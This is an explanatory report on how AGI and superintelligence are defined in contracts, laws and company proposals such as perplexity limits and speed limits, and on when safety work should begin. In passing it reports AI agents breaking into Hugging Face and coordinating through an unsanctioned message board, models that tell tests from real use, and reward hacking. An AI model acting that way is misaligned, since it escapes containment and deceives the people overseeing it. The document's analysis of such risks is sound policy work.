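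In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors. This suited Microsoft, because OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year and could not plausibly claim to be close to that figure. But profit is a poor sign of general intelligence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, and its search engine is not considered AGI. A company that built AGI and gave it away would never meet the definition. The definition also left room for argument, because the systems only had to be capable of earning the money, and someone would have to judge that in advance.

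In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business, it and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that AGI had been achieved. A panel would have had less reason to favour either company. But the companies didn't announce who would sit on it or which definition it would use, and its decision could have depended on who was chosen. Experts who shared Agüera y Arcas's view of AGI would have approved a claim about almost any recent language model, while experts who shared ARC Prize's view would have asked for much more evidence.

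On 27 April 2026 the companies dropped the clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* attributes the timing to OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract.

| Version | Who would decide | What AGI would mean for Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2025 | OpenAI's board | Loss of rights to new technology |
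| October 2025 | OpenAI, subject to an expert panel | An end to its share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to research methods, but rights to models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing: a non-exclusive licence until 2032 and a capped share of revenue until 2030 |

If OpenAI owed Microsoft a fifth of its annual revenue of, say, $50 billion, getting AGI verified two years earlier would save it $20 billion. Four months after the companies removed the clause, OpenAI's president, Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that AGI had arrived. If the October version had still applied, the companies would have had to ask whether he was giving his assessment of Astra or trying to start a negotiation.

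The new contract uses dates instead, which are easy to check but don't depend on what AI can do. If OpenAI builds an AI far more capable than humans in 2029, Microsoft will have the same rights to it as to a chatbot. The companies settled their conflict of interest by giving up the clause's original purpose, which was to deny an investor rights to AGI.

### What most laws measure instead

Lawmakers want their rules to apply to some AI systems and not others, so they can't use a date in place of a definition. Most have avoided the terms AGI and superintelligence and used criteria that are easier to measure, mainly computing power, company revenue and specific dangerous abilities.

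The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", including testing the models for dangers and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The underlying criterion is whether the model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this criterion compares models with each other, applying it doesn't require a definition of "human level".

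California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, draws its line at 10²⁶ operations and includes any later training.

A company can estimate this number before training starts. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text. A parameter is an adjustable number in the network, and a token is a word or part of a word. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

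But computing power is only an input, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. If the amount needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and dangerous models would gradually fall below a fixed threshold. A METR employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks such efficiency gains explain a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The training total also leaves out the computing power a model uses to reason before it answers.

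Lawmakers use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of rules designed for large ones. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House in July 2026, has several tiers. According to amuseonx's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a company reaches the top tier only if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. Companies in that tier would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety plans.

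Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a company's models are, though a reasonable one to what the company can afford. A start-up with almost no sales would fall outside the top tier even if it had spent $20 billion of its investors' money and had the most capable model in the world. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the bill would separately allow the commerce secretary to suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

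SB 53 also lists dangers that developers must plan for, including a model that gives expert-level help with biological or nuclear weapons, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. The law covers cases where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A list like this is much closer to what people are worried about, and a model can pose one of the listed dangers without being good at everything. But lawmakers can only list dangers they have thought of, and testers can miss a model's abilities.

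All of these substitutes are sometimes wrong. The EU allows for this by letting the European Commission classify a model below its threshold as posing systemic risk, using evidence such as benchmark results and numbers of users. Companies can also argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk. This makes mistakes easier to correct, but it also brings back some of the arguments lawmakers tried to avoid by choosing a number.

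### Bills and statements that use the terms

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defined superintelligence in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill they introduced in September 2025. Developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about their most advanced models before releasing them. The bill also calls for a plan for Congress to consider, with nationalisation as one of the options. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, overstates this by saying the department could nationalise the technology if it thought certain disasters were likely enough.

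The bill describes superintelligence as AI that can pursue broad goals on its own for long periods, match or exceed human cognitive performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that get around human control. Since such a system only has to match people, many researchers would call it AGI. But the definition has little effect on companies, because their duty to submit a model depends on whether they used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it.

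The definition would matter much more in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026, which would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. In a summary quoted by WLRN, the term covers systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", as well as systems capable of dominating people, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

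As summarised, the first part of this definition doesn't specify which people or which tasks. Judges might disagree about whether it covers a chess engine or only a machine that matches everybody at everything. If courts accepted Chen and colleagues' argument that existing models already have general intelligence, the ban could cover products that millions of people use. The part about domination is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The final wording may be more precise.

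*Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, also calls for a ban but sets a far higher bar. To count as superintelligence, AI would have to significantly outperform all humans, not just match them. The signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want governments to keep the ban until there is strong public support and scientific agreement on safety.

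A ban on developing superintelligence has to take effect before the system exists. A company training a larger model doesn't know exactly what it will be able to do, and if regulators wait for test results to show that it is superintelligent, the company has already built it. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem, so they track nuclear material and treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough to make a bomb possible. A ban on superintelligence would need a comparable early sign, which might well be computing power again. It would be unfair to expect a short public appeal to define that sign, but legislators would have to define it if they turned the appeal into law.

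Some official texts use the terms in ways that don't require a precise definition. The US defence act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to set up a committee on the future of AI. The committee's tasks include studying technologies that could lead to AGI and rival countries' progress towards it. Its members could disagree about the definition and still write a useful report, because under the act nobody gains a right or breaks a law when a system becomes AGI.

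Similarly, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets no threshold for superintelligence in the commitments that the Associated Press described. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and its promises apply whether or not anyone has built a superintelligence.

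The American and Chinese governments use different names for their talks on AI. After Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, although Reuters reported that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the other term. The difference in names needn't prevent them from discussing hacking incidents.

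In a treaty to limit superintelligence, each country would want to know exactly what the other had promised not to build. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about which weapons were "strategic". The SALT II treaty counted land-based missiles as strategic if their range exceeded 5,500 kilometres, which each side could check by watching the other's test flights. There is not yet a comparable threshold for AI that countries could check.

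### OpenAI's proposed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if its goals perfectly matched theirs. They propose limits on how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Developers could relax the limits as safety methods and human capabilities improved, but would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

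OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had already suggested that companies or governments might cap how much AI's capabilities grew each year. The new proposal caps the level of capability, so even very slow progress would eventually have to pause.

OpenAI says models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It therefore wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can keep track of what a model is doing. It also wants all laboratories to follow the same standards, so that the most cautious ones don't fall behind. In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether its competitors had similar rules.

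In a post on X reproduced by NDTV Profit (2026), Altman described the proposal as a high-level idea. He wrote that society would soon have to decide "how much smarter than people we are comfortable with AI becoming". Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen if one didn't.

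To measure progress towards the limits, OpenAI wants to use perplexity, which it calls "our closest approximation of model IQ", together with other evaluations.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity depends on the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

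perplexity = e^loss

Here n is the number of tokens in the text and p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities. Perplexity is therefore the exponential of the average negative log probability per token. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

For example, if a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, the loss is 1.15 and the perplexity is 3.16. According to the tutorial *Evaluation*, such a perplexity means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens.

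OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed perplexity as a shared measure about a week earlier in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's results as log-perplexity, another name for the loss. The table converts them, assuming the usual natural logarithms. Its third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the right tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Model or ability |
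|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | A model that began to produce major mathematical results |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do. Pachocki thinks this is because models gain most of their abilities in pretraining, when they learn to predict a huge amount of text. Later training and clever instructions mainly bring those abilities out. Benchmarks have to change every few years as models outgrow them, but OpenAI has been able to track perplexity throughout.

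Pachocki also expects that AI could make a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it recently did in mathematics. A limit on perplexity would apply to the resulting models whether people or machines made the discoveries. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specific milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current method of monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

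But Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity. He doesn't know what a model at 0.70 will be able to do, and says developers may not be testing for those abilities today. A limit at 0.70 may be a sensible precaution against the unknown, but it wouldn't be based on evidence that models become dangerous at that point.

### Problems with perplexity as a limit

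Pachocki himself lists four difficulties. The first is that laboratories are hard to compare, partly because they use different test data and train on different mixtures of text. They also divide text into tokens differently, which can change perplexity even when two models predict equally well.

Suppose two models both have an average loss of 0.25 per character. If the first model's tokens average four characters, it has a loss of 1 per token and a perplexity of 2.72. If the second model's tokens average five characters, it has a loss of 1.25 per token and a perplexity of 3.49, even though neither model is better than the other. For this reason, Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* against comparing models with different vocabularies.

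A limit would give companies a reason to make their models look worse on tests, when they usually want them to look good. A company whose model had reached a limit of 0.70 could switch from four-character to five-character tokens, report 0.875 and continue. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests measuring bits per byte, which divides the loss by the text's size in computer storage. Both laboratories in the example would then score about 0.36.

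Someone would still have to choose the test text. OpenAI's published figures are for its own internal code, so a model trained mainly on novels and court judgments would do badly even if it were extremely persuasive. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokens, and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Mowshowitz quotes Suleyman as saying that this is in the same range as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies could run the same test if OpenAI shared the code with them, but they could also train on it. Diario TI reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they don't have the code. If these figures decided who had to stop, OpenAI would have a stake in the result and also control the text used to measure it.

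Pachocki's second difficulty is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about. Google DeepMind researchers said that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For instance, a model that predicts the text of an online medical forum very well will also predict the forum's common mistakes.

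A third difficulty is that perplexity doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers greatly increases what it can do but doesn't lower its perplexity. Mowshowitz finds little difference in OpenAI's graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, though he notes that a change of tokens may have distorted the graph. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 might therefore have allowed most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025. GPT-5, released in that period, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of human abilities.

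Fourth, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. It is above zero because some of any text is unpredictable, such as the name of a new character in a story. If the minimum for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.89 would remove about a quarter of the avoidable loss, while going from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half. Pachocki expects smaller gains in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the minimum. If so, evenly spaced limits would allow increasingly large jumps in ability.

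Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, not how far the model is above people, which is a problem for OpenAI's version of the proposal that Pachocki's list leaves out. Comparing people and models on the same prediction task doesn't help much. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next token. By this measure AI was already superhuman before ChatGPT existed, when it was still far worse than people at most work. A limit on how much smarter than people AI may become would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions but doesn't specify.

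Perplexity is more useful for tracking one company's progress, because the company can keep the test text and tokens the same. For this reason, Mowshowitz wants every leading laboratory to publish its scores, even if outsiders can't yet compare them. A sudden fall in perplexity could be a sign that new abilities are likely, but it isn't a precise measure of a model's intelligence.

### Amodei's proposal for a law

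A few hours before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rival plan. OpenAI proposed standards for companies to agree among themselves, whereas *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of progress. He considers stopping or pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

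Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) gives more details. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block any it considered unsafe. Evaluators inside the companies would have much the same access as employees.

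The most specific part is the speed limit, under which a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days after building a powerful new model before using it to develop a more advanced one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on safety and security.

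By a rough calculation, a company that takes six months to build each model and immediately uses it to build the next would produce six generations in three years. A 90-day wait would reduce that to about four, and a 14-day wait to between five and six. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the company could keep using its older models during the wait.

A waiting period has the considerable advantage that nobody has to decide whether a model is AGI or superintelligent, but lawmakers would still have to define which models it covers. If it covered only a model much more capable than the last one, as Diario TI describes it, a company could avoid it by making a series of small upgrades. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring each upgrade to be compared with the last model that went through a waiting period, but they would need an agreed way to measure the difference.

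Casar thinks Amodei's plan is too weak and responded by repeating his call for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would also need a measure, and the regulator enforcing it would have to decide how much control people must have. Amodei's plan would at least let regulators block a model for a particular danger without first deciding whether it was superintelligent.

Amodei welcomed OpenAI's use of perplexity as a step towards a common measure, according to Diario TI. Anthropic hasn't published its own scores. Mowshowitz suspects that securities law makes publishing them risky for a company that has just sold shares to the public, and that Anthropic may have to wait at least until its quiet period ends on 14 December.

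## When safety work must be done if arrival cannot be recognised

Safety research takes years, so the people who fund it and do it have to decide when to start. Waiting until AGI is clearly close works only if people can recognise a sign of AGI early enough to act on it.

### The fire alarm argument

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it.

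In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) uses this experiment to explain what a fire alarm does. Smoke from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. But people don't want to look foolish, so they check how others are reacting. An alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows there may be a fire and knows that everyone else knows it too, so they can leave without embarrassment.

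His argument about AGI runs roughly as follows:

1. People who want to postpone safety work until AGI is near need some event to tell them when that is.
2. Even leading experts often think an invention is decades away shortly before it arrives.
3. Everyone else knows less than the leading team and will be more surprised.
4. Any impressive result short of AGI is open to argument, because it may only show that the task was easier than people thought.
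5. So no event before AGI itself will make it common knowledge that AGI is near.
6. Without common knowledge, acting will always feel premature, and most people will keep waiting.
7. People who wait for such an event will therefore start too late.

Yudkowsky supports the second step with history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he supervised one. Yudkowsky adds that experts tend to judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work feels with current tools. In 2017 he estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

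He chose cases in which the experts were too pessimistic, and there are plenty in which they were too optimistic, such as nuclear fusion power. But his argument doesn't depend on AGI being near, only on experts feeling much the same fifty years before an invention as they do two years before. A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up. AI forecasts have been somewhat more informative than that, since many have shifted to earlier dates as systems improved, but forecasters still disagree by decades.

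### Warnings and pauses in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited this incident and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as reasons for stronger safeguards. In September, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. It has also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

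These pauses count against Yudkowsky's claim that people will keep waiting until there is common knowledge. OpenAI slowed down while experts were still arguing about whether AGI was close, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of doing so. Anthropic's six-week delay is weaker evidence because, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said it decided on the delay independently of any safety incident.

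The claim that every sign is arguable has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* distinguishes a fire alarm, which people agree means that AGI is imminent, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face was a warning shot. It showed that OpenAI's containment was too weak, but not how far away AGI was. Yudkowsky allowed one exception, an AGI that is already running. But Jensen Huang and Gary Marcus disagreed in September about whether one already was, so even that might not work as an alarm.

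The pauses also don't show that waiting is safe. OpenAI cut its research systems off from the internet after its agents attacked another company, which is the kind of late response Yudkowsky expected. A few weeks' pause is enough to fix a test environment, but probably not to finish a research programme that needs years.

### When the work has to start

Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2032, and that the necessary safety work takes four years. The latest safe starting date depends on how big a risk of being late people will accept:

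latest start = date when the chance of arrival reaches the accepted risk − length of the work

| Accepted chance of being late | Finish by the end of | Start by the end of |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2028 | 2024 |
| 50% | 2032 | 2028 |

In this example, a cautious planner should have started two years ago, even though there is a 50% chance that AGI is at least six years away. Someone who starts at the end of 2026 will finish at the end of 2030. If the chance that AGI has arrived rises evenly between 2028 and 2032, that person has a 30% chance of finishing after it arrives.

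Now suppose AGI arrives at the end of 2030 and people take two years to agree that it has.

| Plan | AGI recognised at once | AGI recognised two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the end of 2026 | Finished just in time | Finished just in time |
| Start when people agree AGI is here | Four years late | Six years late |

The delay in recognising AGI affects only the plan that waits for a signal, not the plan with a fixed starting date. Even with a perfect test for AGI, the plan that waits would be four years late. To avoid this, a signal would have to come and be accepted at least four years before AGI. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni has argued that "canaries", or earlier achievements by AI, will give warning. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this helps only if there is ample time between those achievements and AGI.

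When safety work must start depends as much on how long the work will take as on the date of arrival, and nobody knows how long it will take. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay didn't expect a solution within fifty years. If the work takes that long, even someone willing to accept a 50% chance of finishing late should have started by the end of 1982.

### The case for waiting

Researchers who start early may work on the wrong problem. In 2014 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, analysed when work on existential risks does the most good. He imagined someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer, then finds that another danger mattered more or that other researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because the details of a threat are harder to see when it is far away. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth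 less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

Some of the work Yudkowsky praised in 2017 illustrates the problem, because it concerned systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, while the leading systems of the next few years began by learning to predict text. But early work can also stay relevant. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues wrote about systems that earn their reward by exploiting a loophole, and ten years later METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often did this in tests.

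Ord also gave reasons to do some things early. Changing direction, training people and recruiting others all help more the sooner they happen, and an hour spent on recruitment might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in sequence. If four years of safety work consist of four stages that must be done in order, hiring four times as many people won't finish it in one year.

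He later added Owen Cotton-Barratt's point that early research is a hedge against early arrival. If AGI comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on making it safe, so each extra researcher will have made a bigger difference.

Ord relied on a survey of experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, which left about 25 years. He therefore recommended a decade of mostly training, recruitment and planning, followed by more direct research. That decade ended in 2024, and many forecasts are now earlier than 2040, so his analysis supports direct research much more strongly now than when he wrote it.

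Postponing a particular project can still be reasonable if the people responsible can say what they are waiting to learn and when they will start even if they haven't learned it. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers know that aliens will land in thirty years. People would start thinking about the landing at once, and anyone who proposed doing nothing yet would have to give a schedule for starting.

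### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a similar choice, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act on limited evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared, or it may be too late to prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. If the evidence is becoming less reliable, the case for waiting is weaker.

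Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends handling most risks by releasing a technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. This approach fails when a single incident could seriously harm humanity. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and had to rule that out by calculation before the first test.

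However, Google DeepMind postpones preparing for severe risks that would require abilities not yet in sight, including most risks from superintelligence, until more evidence is available. It assumes that AI won't improve in large sudden jumps, so researchers will see each danger coming, and that AI will speed up safety research along with everything else.

This is a sensible way to avoid wasted work, but it again requires a signal, this time for when to start the postponed work. One postponed risk is that a model's goals might change as it learns during use. Google DeepMind thought models were still too poor at this kind of learning, and cited the ARC-AGI puzzles as a test of it. Astra's score on the newest version of that test was nearly perfect with one harness but much lower with another. Somebody now has to decide whether these results are good enough to stop postponing work on the risk.

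### If-then commitments

People can prepare for a specific danger without agreeing on whether AGI is near. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", with a delay if the safeguards aren't ready. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year and someone who never expects it can both accept such a promise, because it imposes little burden until a model gets close to having that ability. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

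His main example is a model that could coach a college graduate without deep expertise through making a biological or chemical weapon. With the model's help, the graduate would need a substantial chance of success, such as more than 10%, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. A company with such a model could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and would have to store it where terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

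Nobody can run the real experiment, so testers use substitutes. They might ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless microbe, or just give the model questions about biology. If the model does badly on easy questions, it probably can't help anyone through the real task. Karnofsky also recommends a buffer, making safeguards compulsory when a model gets near the threshold. Otherwise a company that needs a year to build them would have to stop for a year after crossing it.

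A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and training people to respond to it. If-then commitments similarly settle the response before anyone has a reason to argue about it, though they don't make the evidence clearer.

A reader of *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, a post that recommends such commitments, summarised the plan as "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". The worry is fair if the buffer is small or the promise is voluntary.

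### The companies' thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of a particular ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. The table paraphrases some of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
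|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training; a higher level covers novel weapons | "High" if it helps novices make known weapons, "Critical" if it helps experts make dangerous new ones | Helps people with limited resources enough to add severe expected harm |
| Hacking | No formal threshold as of 2025 | "Critical" if it can attack many well-protected systems without human guidance | Helps with major attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
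| Automated AI research | A sustained doubling in the pace of progress, attributable to AI | "Critical" if it fully automates the research | Can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how such a threshold can prompt safety work without a decision on whether a model is AGI. In August the company said that Astra might be Critical for hacking, and it began strengthening safeguards before it was sure. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems.

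Anthropic's test for automated research is much harder to apply. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace this autumn was about double the earlier one, but the threshold fell well inside the margin of error. The test's wording seemed precise when the pace was nowhere near double, but now someone has to decide how many months count as "sustained" and how much of the change is due to AI. Suppose the pace has doubled, but extra staff and chips would have made progress 1.4 times as fast anyway. AI then accounts for a further factor of only about 1.4, and the company is well short of the threshold.

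*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024) calls for a treaty under which countries would stop when AI came too close to escaping human control, with government AI safety institutes deciding when that point had been reached. A commenter complained that this left the crucial detail to the institutes. Experts may well be the right people to choose the threshold, but they would need to choose it before a company reached it.

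### Changes to the commitments in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary, so companies can rewrite them. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Karnofsky had suggested such an escape clause for cases where a less careful rival was close to building a more capable model. The reasoning is understandable, but in a close race the clause could apply to every company at once.

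OpenAI's changes went mostly in the other direction. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe.

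*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies should also honour the promises they would have made in 2020. One of its imagined triggers is an AI that seems to deceive people or only pretends to share their goals. The post says that models have now met or nearly met all its triggers, so companies should pause. Its author chose the triggers with hindsight, so they are weak evidence of what anyone would have promised. But the post is a good argument for writing triggers down early, since people get used to each new ability as it arrives.

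### Dangers missing from the list

A list of thresholds protects people only from the dangers on it, and Karnofsky accepts that the most important risks may be ones nobody has thought of yet. The attack on Hugging Face was partly a risk of this kind. OpenAI already had thresholds for how well a model could hack, but METR found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on a board they weren't supposed to have. A single model's hacking ability is a poor guide to what such a group will do. OpenAI now also tests whether its models can contact agents they are meant to be isolated from.

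Karnofsky replies that one safeguard can work against many dangers. Protecting a model from theft, for example, helps whether the thief wants to make a virus, rob a bank or do something nobody has foreseen. Companies can start on safeguards like this without waiting for a threshold. But he concedes that if-then commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. If people gradually hand decisions over to AI, there may be no single model or test result at which they should have stopped.
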